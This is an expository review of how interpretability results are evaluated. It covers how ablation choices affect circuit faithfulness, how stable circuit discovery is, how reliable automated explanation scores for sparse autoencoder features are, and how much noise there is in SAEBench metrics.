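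The ablated component can be a node, an edge or a whole path from input to output. Ablating a node changes what every later part of the network receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what one recipient receives. Ablating a path is more specific still, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so it is often impractical. Suppose a head sends its output to 50 later components and the circuit includes only two of those edges. A node-level test leaves all 50 edges intact, so the circuit's measured performance includes the effects of 48 edges outside it. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested circuits both ways on a task of copying a word from earlier in the text. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept all the outgoing edges of the circuit's nodes.

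In ablation, the researcher replaces an activation with another value. Zero is the simplest choice, but later layers may rely on the activation's usual level, so zeros can break the model for reasons unrelated to the task. Random noise has a similar problem. Mean ablation uses the average over a set of prompts, and resample ablation (also called activation patching) uses the value from one other prompt. Both remove only information that varies between prompts. Wang and colleagues used averages over sentences with three different names, which have the same grammar as the task's sentences but no right answer.

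*CircuitKIT* (2026) shows how much this choice can matter. Twelve circuits from several model families all scored at least 0.91 with activation patching, and six scored 1.00. With zeros as the replacement, the scores ranged from 0.24 for Gemma 2 2B to 1.00 for Phi-2, both on the indirect-object task. A reader would think the circuits equally good from the patching scores alone, but would conclude from the zero-ablation scores alone that the discovery method fails on Gemma.

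The replacement value also affects the model's accuracy when every component is ablated, which is the bottom of the scale. Miller and colleagues studied a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. When they mean-ablated every component, the model was right about a third of the time, the same as guessing. When they resampled every component, it was right 0% of the time, because the replacement activations came from an athlete in a different sport and so pointed to a wrong answer.

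Token positions are the places in the text where the ablation applies. If a circuit includes a head only at the last word of the sentence, a researcher can ablate that head at all other positions or leave it intact everywhere.

The last two choices, direction and set, are easiest to understand together. The researcher can run the model on a normal ("clean") prompt and insert activations from a corrupted one, or do the reverse, and can replace either the circuit or everything else. A good circuit should give a different result in each case:

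| Prompt | Replaced part | Inserted activations | Expected result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | Circuit | Corrupted | Behaviour disappears |
| Corrupted | Circuit | Clean | Behaviour returns |
| Clean | Everything else | Corrupted | Behaviour remains |
| Corrupted | Everything else | Clean | Behaviour stays absent |

Researchers have used both the second and third rows to measure faithfulness, but the second is more lenient because clean activations that enter at the circuit can travel on through edges outside it. In the third row, clean information can flow only through the circuit.

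### The indirect-object circuit tested again

Miller and colleagues then kept the circuit of Wang and colleagues fixed and changed the test. The original test used mean ablation of nodes at specific token positions, and gave 87%. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised scores substantially. Scores fell when they used resampling instead of averaging, or ablated at every token position instead of specific ones. Some combinations gave more than 100%, which means that the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does. Others gave less than 0%, which means that the circuit prefers the wrong name.

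The edge-level test at specific positions, which Miller and colleagues consider the best match to the original hypothesis, gave the most awkward result, a median score well over 100%. A circuit that outperforms the model must be missing something that restrains the model's preference, so the higher score doesn't make it a better explanation.

Smaller details also changed the score. Faithfulness was systematically higher when the names appeared in the order Tom, Anna, Tom, Anna (BABA) than in the order Anna, Tom, Tom, Anna (ABBA). It also rose with the number of sentences used to compute the averages. The original study used about seven per sentence template. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), name order also affected the faithfulness of an automatically discovered GPT-2 circuit. The circuit was discovered on ABBA sentences and had a faithfulness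 of −0.12 on ABBA sentences and 0.20 on BABA sentences.

Even the order of two arithmetic steps matters. Take two prompts with these invented logit differences:

| | Full model | Circuit | Circuit as a share of the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2 | 137.5% |

Dividing the averages gives 2/2.25, or 89%, while averaging the percentages gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores with the second. Percentages for single prompts become extreme when the full model is only slightly more likely to output one name than the other, since a circuit score of 1 is 10,000% of a model score of 0.01. This probably explains why some prompts in the re-test scored tens of thousands of percent.

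Dividing the averages avoids this problem but lets errors on different prompts cancel out. In the example, the circuit is 1 too low on the first prompt and 0.5 too high on the second, so the average shortfall is only 0.25 although the average size of the errors is 0.75. In the re-test, the middle half of the prompts covered a range of up to 50 percentage points. The circuit therefore matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences, and Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

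The re-test undermines the 87% as a measure of how much of the mechanism Wang and colleagues had found, but it doesn't refute their whole account of how GPT-2 does the task. They had other evidence for the role of particular heads. For example, the heads said to move names to the output do copy names in over 95% of cases. They also predicted from the account that an extra sentence repeating the other name would make GPT-2 prefer the wrong name more often, since the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name. With the extra sentence, the share of examples on which GPT-2 preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23%.

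### When the true circuit depends on the ablation

A network with a known algorithm might show which ablation is correct. Miller and colleagues looked at tiny transformers that a tool called Tracr compiles from short programs. One of these programs outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are x. For the input y, x, z, x, w, the correct output is 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4, 2/5.

In the compiled network, one edge runs from the input directly to an attention head in the second layer. The head uses this edge only for the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input. If a researcher replaces the edge's activation with the one from another input, the network therefore works as before, and the edge doesn't count as part of the circuit. If the researcher replaces the activation with zeros, the positions are lost and the output is wrong, so the edge does count as part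 of the circuit.

This had already distorted a comparison. Conmy and colleagues had tested three circuit discovery algorithms on the network and counted the edge as part of the correct circuit. That is right for zero ablation, but the algorithms used or approximated resample ablation, so they seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues removed the edge from the correct circuit and adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges instead of nodes. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

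A set of prompts isn't enough to define the correct circuit, even when every weight is known, because the ablation partly defines the task. For the indirect-object sentences, zero ablation tests for everything the model needs, including the information that a name should come next. Mean ablation over sentences with the same grammar leaves that information in place, so it tests only how the model chooses between names. Both tasks are reasonable to study, but they have different circuits.

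Researchers studying image classifiers ran into the same problem earlier. A saliency map marks the pixels that matter most to a classifier's decision, and a deletion test removes those pixels and measures how far the classifier's confidence falls. Researchers have to replace the pixels with something, such as black, grey, blur or noise. The classifier may never have seen such images in training, so its confidence can fall because the image is unfamiliar rather than because the pixels were important. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the classifier on the altered images. This makes the images familiar, but the test then measures a different classifier from the one the map was supposed to explain.

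### Circuit discovery as statistical estimation

Miller and colleagues mostly took a fixed circuit and varied the test. The circuit itself also depends on the prompts and settings used to find it. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat circuit discovery like an opinion poll, in which a sample of prompts stands for a much larger population. The importance of an edge e on one prompt x is the change in the model's output Y when the edge carries its activation from a corrupted prompt x′ instead:

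S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, with e taken from x′) − Y(x)

Researchers estimate the average of S over all prompts of the relevant kind from a limited sample, then keep the edges with the highest scores. Small errors in the estimate can change which edges they keep, because an edge just below the cutoff in one sample may be just above it in the next.

Méloux and colleagues first computed exact scores for edges in GPT-2 small. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's score was often close to half its mean. Computing exact scores takes a separate run of the model for every edge and prompt, so most researchers use edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates them from gradients. With EAP, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

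If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. As a rough estimate, assuming normally distributed errors, an edge whose true score is 10% above the cutoff would then average below it, and be left out of the circuit, in about 18% of samples. With exact scores and a standard deviation of half the mean, that would happen in about 3% of samples. More prompts would lower both percentages.

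To measure the effect on whole circuits, they used the bootstrap, a standard statistical method. They built a new data set by drawing prompts at random from the original, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit again. They did this 100 times and compared the circuits by their Jaccard index, which is the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that occur in either. Two circuits of 20 edges that share 15 have an index of 15/25 = 0.6.

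The study covered three models and three tasks: identifying indirect objects, subject-verb agreement, and completing a span of years with a later year ("greater-than"). This table gives the average Jaccard index, with the circuit error in brackets. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differed from the full model's. The table has no bootstrap figure for GPT-2 on the greater-than task.

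| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect object | 0.67 (0.11) | 0.39 (0.66) | 0.34 (0.69) |
| Subject-verb agreement | 1.00 (0.08) | 0.66 (0.80) | 0.69 (0.75) |
| Greater-than | – | 0.42 (0.21) | 0.33 (0.21) |

The only perfectly stable circuit consists of a single edge under the default settings, so its stability is less impressive than it looks. Several of the unstable circuits hardly work. The Llama circuits for indirect objects and subject-verb agreement gave a different answer from the model on about two thirds of prompts or more. Nobody would accept them as explanations, so their instability is weak evidence about circuits that researchers would publish. The greater-than circuits are better evidence, because they agreed with the model on 79% of prompts and still shared well under half of their edges.

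The average Jaccard index was 0.56 with the bootstrap, 0.79 with newly generated data sets and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that the general mechanism is more stable than the list of edges. But the three averages aren't directly comparable, because the paraphrasing test left out subject-verb agreement. The Llama 3.2 1B circuit for indirect objects also had an error of only 0.15 on new data sets, against 0.66 with the bootstrap, a gap large enough to suggest that the conditions differed in more than the choice of sample.

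Changing the settings had an even larger effect than changing the prompts. For the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama, two versions of the same algorithm gave circuits with 28 and 10 edges. The versions differed in how they combined scores across prompts and in the replacement value. The circuits' errors were almost equal, at 0.19 and 0.20, but they had only three edges in common (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Arora and colleagues also got smaller circuits of neurons by changing only how they estimated importance.

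Circuits with different edges may still implement the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues searched for circuits for their copying task in five Pythia models, using prompts made of rarer or more common words. In the largest model, circuits from two searches on words of the same frequency had an average Jaccard index of only 0.39. But edges that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency band improved accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands' circuits were enough to reach at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. These circuits were much more accurate than most of the Llama circuits in the bootstrap study. The results suggest that a network often has several interchangeable routes for the same computation, and that the search algorithm picks among them more or less by chance.

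How much a low Jaccard index matters therefore depends on what the circuit is used for. If someone wants to know roughly how a model copies words, interchangeable edges are a minor problem. But they are a serious problem for someone who wants to disable a behaviour by removing the listed edges, because the model may still produce it through other edges.

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the average Jaccard index and the variation in circuit error over at least 100 bootstrap samples. They tentatively suggest a minimum index of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, which only the one-edge circuit in the table reaches. They also recommend testing other settings and varying the corruption strength. When they corrupted prompts with random noise, the important edges changed with the amount of noise. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping the edges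 that most runs select.

Stability can be much higher in other set-ups. The twelve circuits in *CircuitKIT*, which consist of nodes rather than edges, had average Jaccard indices of 0.80 to 0.92 across three random seeds. The bootstrap study mostly covers EAP and its variants, and it counts all edges equally, so a circuit with a stable core and many unimportant edges would look unstable. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge both limits, but they expect similar instability in other algorithms that also average over a sample and apply a cutoff.

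### Precise claims or a common standard

Miller and colleagues therefore ask researchers to describe every choice in the ablation and say exactly which task they expect the circuit to perform. Some choices then follow from the claim. A circuit that consists of edges needs a test that ablates edges, and one that names token positions needs a test at those positions. This precision makes single results easier to interpret, but it doesn't make results from different papers comparable, because each paper can still use a different test.

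The alternative is to fix the test for everyone, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) did in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It compares methods for finding circuits on four tasks and four language models. Every prompt comes with a fixed counterfactual prompt, which supplies the replacement activations. Researchers submit their circuits, and the benchmark scores them on a private test set with the normalised formula for faithfulness. To compare circuits made of different units, it counts a node as all of its outgoing edges, so a head with 50 outgoing edges adds 50 to the size of a circuit.

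The benchmark measures faithfulness at circuit sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges and plots it as a curve. Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers used "faithfulness" for two different goals, and gave each its own score. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and is higher for circuits that do the task well. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and is lower for circuits that behave like the model, including its weaknesses. If method A has a faithfulness of 0.9 at every size and method B has 1.5, B has the better CPR (1.5 vs. 0.9) and A has the better CMD (0.1 vs. 0.5).

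The same reversal occurs in real results. On multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1 8B, NAP-IG, a method that scores nodes, had the best CPR (1.87, against 1.00 for EAP), but EAP had the best CMD (0.09, against 0.33 for NAP-IG). Three teams entered eight methods in a public competition on the benchmark. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that no method clearly won, because the best one depended on the metric. Combining several methods gave especially good CPR scores. One of the strongest entries on CMD used the bootstrap to discard edges whose effect changed sign across samples, so checking stability can also improve a circuit.

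A method's CPR and CMD scores can come from different circuits. For any one series of circuits, CMD is at least the distance between CPR and 1. A variant of EAP called EAP-IG-inputs had a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 for indirect objects in Gemma 2 2B. Circuits with that CPR would have a CMD of at least 2.20, so the two scores must come from different circuits built from the same importance scores.

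A common test also favours methods that use the same ablation as the test. For indirect objects in GPT-2, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when it used counterfactual activations as the replacement during the search, and 0.29 when it used averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the benchmark evaluates with counterfactual activations. As with the compiled transformers, a method that looks for the mean-ablation circuit loses points on a test for the counterfactual one, even if it finds the mean-ablation circuit exactly. Mueller and colleagues describe a benchmark as a claim about what a field should consider important, and acknowledge that their counterfactual prompts and metric help to define the task.

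The two responses are compatible and suit different purposes. A benchmark is better for comparing discovery algorithms, since it at least gives them all the same test. For a claim about one circuit in one model, the test has to match the claim, and a method's high benchmark rank doesn't guarantee that it will work well in that case. EAP-IG-inputs did best on average in the original benchmark results, but when Bayat Makou and colleagues tried EAP-IG on their copying task, its circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy in the larger Pythia models. ACDC, an older algorithm that removes edges one at a time, recovered 79% to 99% with circuits of the same size.

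## Explanation scores assigned by language models

A circuit made of SAE features is readable only if someone knows what each feature responds to. A large SAE can have millions of features, too many for people to describe by hand. Researchers therefore have language models write the descriptions and grade them, and often use the average grade to compare SAEs.

### The pipeline and its four scores

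Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in 2023, when they had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version for SAEs. They ran a model on 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they gave a language model, the explainer, 40 short snippets on which the feature fired, and it described what the snippets had in common. A second model, the scorer, received the description and new snippets and predicted where the feature fires. The score measures how good the predictions are.

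The choice of snippets shown to the explainer affects both the description and its score. For one feature, the snippets with the highest activations led to a description about buffers that separate or protect things, which scored 0.80. Snippets from the whole range of activations led to a broader description that included "buff" and "Buffy" and scored 0.95. For a feature about food, the high-activation snippets led to the better description, which scored 0.89, compared with 0.57 for snippets from the whole range.

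There are several ways to score the predictions. In simulation, the original method, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

In detection, the scorer reads whole snippets and predicts which ones activate the feature. A common summary is the AUC, the probability that a random activating snippet gets a higher rating than a random non-activating one, with ties counting half. For yes-or-no answers, the AUC is the average of the accuracy on activating snippets and the accuracy on non-activating ones. A scorer that accepts 5 of 10 activating snippets and rejects 8 of 10 non-activating ones gets (0.5 + 0.8)/2 = 0.65, compared with an average of 0.5 for random guessing.

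Fuzzing is similar but works on tokens. Some tokens in each snippet are marked, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the description.

Purity, which Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, introduced, measures whether a feature fires strongly only on the described concept. The scorer rates ordinary texts as 0 (concept absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present), and the researchers discard the 1s. They rank the remaining texts by the feature's activation and compute the average precision:

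AP = Σⱼ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the share of the top j texts that contain the concept, and rⱼ is the share of all texts containing the concept that are in the top j. If the texts ranked first, second and fourth out of five contain it, the purity is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/3 = 0.92. If the texts ranked second, third and fifth contain it instead, the purity is 0.59.

Different scoring methods often rank explanations differently. Across 800 descriptions, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between simulation and fuzzing, but only 0.44 between simulation and detection. A feature for web addresses scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because it is easier to recognise a marked address than to predict which parts of it activate the feature. Puri and colleagues found that the 10% of features with the best simulation scores had lower purity than average.

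### How much the scores depend on the pipeline

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how far these four scores change when the features stay the same and the pipeline changes. They used SAEs on one layer each of Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and about 250 features in most experiments. They varied:

- the corpus (the Pile and C4, which are both general text collections, Wikipedia, and code from GitHub)
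- the random draw of ten snippets from the 100 on which a feature fires most strongly, with five draws
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording of the description, with three paraphrases of each original

For comparison, they also scored three SAE architectures: standard, BatchTopK and Matryoshka.

Their main measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

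The variance within features measures how much one feature's score changes when the pipeline changes. If the variance is 0.01 between features and 0.03 within them, the ICC is 0.25, so only a quarter of the variation reflects lasting differences between features. By the usual convention, an ICC under 0.5 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is good. The table gives the ICC for Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second.

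| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

An estimated ratio of variances can be negative even though the true ratio can't. The values near zero mean that a feature's simulation or purity score in one draw barely predicted its score in another. Paraphrasing did little harm, except to fuzzing. Fuzzing scores averaged only 0.51 to 0.57, barely above guessing, so there was little difference between features to measure. Paulo and colleagues got a typical fuzzing score of about 0.76 with their set-up, so the poor result may not apply to every version of fuzzing.

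Van der Ben and colleagues also estimated how much of the total variance came from each source. For simulation on Pythia-160M, they report 59% from the draw and under 7% from the SAE architecture, though their detailed table lists 50% and 2%. The four pipeline choices together accounted for more variance than architecture for every score on both models.

The percentages describe scores of single features, so they don't by themselves rule out comparing architectures. A comparison of SAEs averages over hundreds of features, which mostly cancels errors that are independent between features. Averaging doesn't cancel shifts that affect all features at once, and the draws produced large shifts of this kind. On Pythia-160M, the average simulation score was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another, while the largest gap between architectures was 0.15. In the same two draws on Apertus-8B, the averages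 were 0.46 and −0.13.

Chance alone is an unlikely cause, since averages over that many features should differ by only a few hundredths. Something shared by all features in a draw, perhaps a random seed, probably contributed. If so, some of the 59% comes from how this experiment was set up, and using the same draw for every SAE would remove much of the problem. Simulation may also have been unusually noisy here, because the published prompt has the language model predict one number per text rather than one per token.

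Detection averages were much steadier, at 0.61 to 0.63 across the Pythia draws. The architecture results are still hard to trust. On Apertus-8B, BatchTopK had the best detection score of the three architectures (0.70, against 0.62 for both others) but the worst simulation score (0.51, against 0.64 and 0.68). In the draw experiment, the same BatchTopK SAE on the same corpus averaged only 0.60 on detection, a drop of 0.10 that is larger than its 0.08 lead over the other architectures.

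### Stable averages and unstable features

The average explanation score can stay the same while the scores of individual features change a lot. Suppose three features score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in one run and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in the next. The average is 0.7 both times, but the feature that scored highest in the first run scores lowest in the second. This matters a great deal to someone who picks the best-described features to monitor in a deployed model, though it hardly matters if they only want the average for the SAE.

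To measure this, van der Ben and colleagues compared the lists of the k highest-scoring features from different runs. They took the Jaccard index J of two lists, the same measure of overlap that Méloux and colleagues used for circuits, and divided it by roughly what random lists would give. With N features in total:

lift = J / [k / (2N − k)]

A lift of 1 means that two lists overlap as much as expected by chance. For top-10 lists from different draws on Pythia-160M, the lift was 0.82 for simulation, 1.68 for purity, 2.09 for detection and 6.19 for fuzzing. The draw experiment had 239 features, so two random lists of ten would share 0.4 features on average. The simulation lists shared about 0.3, and the fuzzing lists, which overlapped most, shared only two or three. Paraphrasing left about nine of the ten features on the detection list unchanged.

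Ties probably make the detection lists look worse. With ten activating and ten non-activating snippets, detection scores can only be multiples of 0.05, so many of the 239 features must share scores, and the order of tied features is arbitrary. More snippets per feature would reduce both ties and noise.

The ICC also gives a rough idea of how much to discount a high score. The expected score in a new draw is

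average + ICC × (first score − average)

For detection on Pythia-160M, the average score is about 0.62 and the ICC is 0.18, so a feature picked for its score of 0.80 should score only about 0.65 next time. Averaging scores over n draws raises the ICC to n × ICC / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC). By this formula, reaching an ICC of 0.75 for detection would take 14 draws on Pythia-160M and 40 on Apertus-8B. For simulation, no number of draws would be enough if the true ICC is zero.

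Repeating the scoring can reveal variation that comparing the descriptions would miss. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly the same description, about algebraic equations and variables. The simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73 across the draws, while the detection score was 0.65 every time.

Some of the variation in scores between corpora may reflect real properties of the feature, whereas variation caused by the draw, the explainer or the wording is always error. A feature for programming syntax should score badly on Wikipedia, and that low score is useful to someone who plans to use the feature on ordinary prose. The corpus also determines which features researchers can score. Of 258 Pythia features that fired on at least one corpus, only 190 fired on all four. But specialisation is a poor explanation for score differences between the Pile and C4, which contain similar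 text. The top-10 simulation lists from those two corpora overlapped no more than expected by chance.

### A stability check and a reporting checklist

Van der Ben and colleagues propose repeating the scoring, changing one choice at a time, before interpreting the scores. They recommend starting with the random draw because it is easy to repeat. A score passes if its ICC is at least 0.5 and its top-k lift is at least 2. None of the four scores reached an ICC of 0.5 across draws on either model.

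The threshold for lift is too lenient for choosing features to monitor. With 239 features, a lift of 2 means that two top-10 lists share fewer than one feature on average. Reporting the number of shared features would be more informative.

Their checklist for papers has five items:

- the corpus, with its size and type of text
- how many activating examples the explainer saw and how the researchers selected them
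- the number of independent draws
- the explainer's name and version
- at least one measure of stability

The list leaves out the scorer, the language model that assigns the scores, and the study used only one, Gemini Flash. Paulo and colleagues found that smaller scorers give lower scores, so papers should name the scorer too. Switching between related models may matter less. In *C2R*, a 2026 paper on a new way to train SAEs, scores from GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 correlated at 0.81 to 0.94.

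The study covered one layer per model and between 100 and 267 features per condition. It didn't test every combination of choices, so van der Ben and colleagues call their variance estimates approximate and don't claim that the result holds for other scorers, layers or architectures. They tested reliability but not validity.

### High scores without understanding

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that the test snippets can reveal the answer. Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE features, stores fuzzing results for GPT-2 small. Its activating snippets are usually cropped so that the strongest activation is on the middle token. Chen tested a rule that ignores the description and answers yes whenever the middle token is marked. On 500 features, the rule scored 0.979 and the language models scored 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the site's code,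 but the rule still scored 0.880 with randomly placed marks on the non-activating snippets.

This doesn't show that the language models used the shortcut, and they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. Chen also didn't find that the shortcut reorders features. Simulation scores on cropped snippets and on ordinary text had a rank correlation of 0.73 over 49 features. But a score of 0.84 is weak evidence of a good description if a rule can score higher without using the description. Chen recommends cropping at random positions and reporting the best such rule's score next to every score. Shuffling the descriptions between features is another useful control. On randomly cropped text, a commercial model called Jev had a simulation score of 0.33 with the right descriptions and 0.01 with shuffled ones, so it was clearly using the descriptions.

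A feature with a good description can also fail to fire on most of the text it should detect. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested whether features fire on newly generated text that is meant to activate them. Eight features had explanation scores above 0.9 but never fired on the new text, although the way the text was generated may explain this for three of them. An alarm built on such a feature could fail to go off when the concept appears.

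### Scoring without a written description

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, leave out the description. They consider a feature interpretable if someone who has seen examples can tell where else it fires, even without being able to put the pattern into words. In their intruder test, a person or language model sees five snippets, four of which activate a feature, and has to find the one that doesn't. Paulo and Belrose did the test themselves on 105 features and were right 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

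They also tried a cheaper test, example embedding, which uses a small model to turn snippets into vectors. A feature scores well if its activating snippets are more similar to each other than to other snippets. This table gives each automated score's correlation with the human results:

| Score | Needs a description | Correlation with human intruder test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Example embedding | No | 0.78 |
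| Fuzzing | Yes | 0.77 |
| Intruder test by a language model | No | 0.75 |
| Detection | Yes | 0.48 |

Scores that left out the description did not match human judgement noticeably better than fuzzing scores did. Example embedding also needed a specially trained model; without one, its correlation was only 0.42. Detection had the weakest correlation in the table, although van der Ben and colleagues found it the most stable score overall.

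These tests remove the effects of the explainer and the wording, but the corpus and the draw can still affect the result, and those were the larger sources of variance for simulation, detection and purity. Paulo and Belrose reduce the noise by sampling snippets from ten levels of activation and giving the language model 100 prompts per feature, but they don't report how much the scores change between draws. A good intruder score also doesn't show what a feature means, so a person choosing features to monitor still needs a description and a way to test it.

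## Whether benchmark scores track the quality of a sparse autoencoder

Reconstruction accuracy and explanation scores each measure one property of an SAE. A good result on either doesn't show that the SAE helps anyone find or change a concept in the model. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench, which gives each SAE eight scores, to test more of what people want from SAEs. It has become the standard benchmark for new variants. In May 2026, SAEBench co-author David Chanin audited six of its metrics and advised researchers to stop using two of them.

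### The eight metrics

Earlier sections covered two SAEBench metrics, loss recovered and automated interpretability. The second is a detection score averaged over 1,000 features. The other six metrics start from concepts the researchers chose in advance.

Sparse probing tests whether a few features are enough to detect a concept, such as "this text is in French". The researchers pick the k features whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept, and train a probe on those features alone. The score is the probe's accuracy on new texts, averaged over 35 yes-or-no tasks from five data sets.

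Feature absorption occurs when a specific feature takes over part of what a more general feature represents. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Since "short" always starts with S, training can lower L0 by leaving the S feature off on that word and building its direction into the "short" feature. The S feature might then fire on 95% of words that start with S and fail on the rest for no visible reason. SAEBench measures absorption by how much of the first-letter information sits in features other than the main first-letter features.

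To test unlearning, the researchers set features typical of dangerous biology to negative values and measure how much the model's accuracy falls on questions about that subject. They count only settings in which the model keeps at least 99% of its accuracy on unrelated subjects.

RAVEL tests whether an edit changes one fact without changing others. For example, copying some feature activations from the word "Tokyo" to the word "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. The disentanglement score averages a "cause" score, which measures whether the target fact changed, and an "isolation" score, which measures whether the other facts stayed the same.

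Spurious correlation removal (SCR) begins with a deliberately biased classifier. In its training data every professor is male and every nurse female, so it can rely on gender as well as profession. The researchers ablate the N features most closely tied to gender and test the classifier on balanced data:

SCR = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

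If the biased classifier is right 60% of the time, the unbiased one 90%, and ablation raises the biased one to 75%, SCR is 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses several classes, such as five professions, with a probe for each. The researchers ablate the N features that matter most to one class:

TPP = average drop in accuracy of the targeted probe − average drop in accuracy of the other probes

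A drop of 25 points for the targeted probe and 5 for the others gives 0.20. (The paper prints the formula with the opposite sign, which would give the best SAEs negative scores.)

### Architectures that change places

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, covering seven architectures, three dictionary widths and six levels of sparsity. They used the same data in the same order throughout. Their main finding was that better reconstruction at a given sparsity doesn't reliably lead to better scores on more practical metrics.

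The clearest case is the Matryoshka SAE, which ranked fifth of seven on loss recovered at an L0 below 100. The order from best to worst was BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-anneal and ReLU. But at an L0 of 40 to 200, Matryoshka SAEs were best on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, and best or nearly best on sparse probing. ReLU, which was last on loss recovered, had the best results on one-feature probing, though only at an L0 above 200.

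Other choices also changed the ranking. Wider dictionaries improved scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability, but made absorption worse and lowered SCR for most architectures. TPP and RAVEL scores were better with an L0 above 400, while SCR, a close relative of TPP, was usually best between 20 and 200. Karvonen and colleagues therefore advise testing new SAEs at several sparsity levels and do not combine the eight metrics into one score, because any weights would be arbitrary.

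The baseline's training also affected the comparison. In a first release in December 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that ReLU SAEs had less absorption than the newer types. After they improved the training of the ReLU SAEs, these had the most absorption. They think the first set scored well because many of its features were dead, which is a defect.

### Repeated runs on one fixed SAE

These reversals are informative only if the scores are reliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested sparse probing, SCR, TPP, RAVEL, automated interpretability and sae-probes, a version of sparse probing with 113 data sets. SAEBench added sae-probes after its own publication, taking it from a study of whether SAEs help with probing. The audit leaves out unlearning, which needs chat models, and absorption, which diagnoses one fault.

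Chanin first ran each metric five times on the same public SAE for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random seed, so any spread in the scores is noise from the evaluation. If someone scores two SAEs once each, they can't treat a difference smaller than this spread as real.

Suppose the two SAEs are equally good and each score has a standard deviation of σ. The difference between two independent scores then has a variance of σ² + σ² = 2σ², so its standard deviation is σ√2. If σ were known, 95% of differences would fall within 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 standard deviations of zero. But Chanin had only an estimate s from five runs, which may be too low. The t-distribution with four degrees of freedom allows for this and replaces 1.96 with 2.776:

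smallest reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation s | Smallest reliable difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
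| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

On sae-probes, a lead of 0.01 is large enough to count, but 0.005 is too small. On TPP with 50 ablated features, another SAE would need a score of about 0.18, almost double, for one run of each to show that it was better. With 10 ablated features, the threshold is about 0.04, which is larger than the average score of 0.025.

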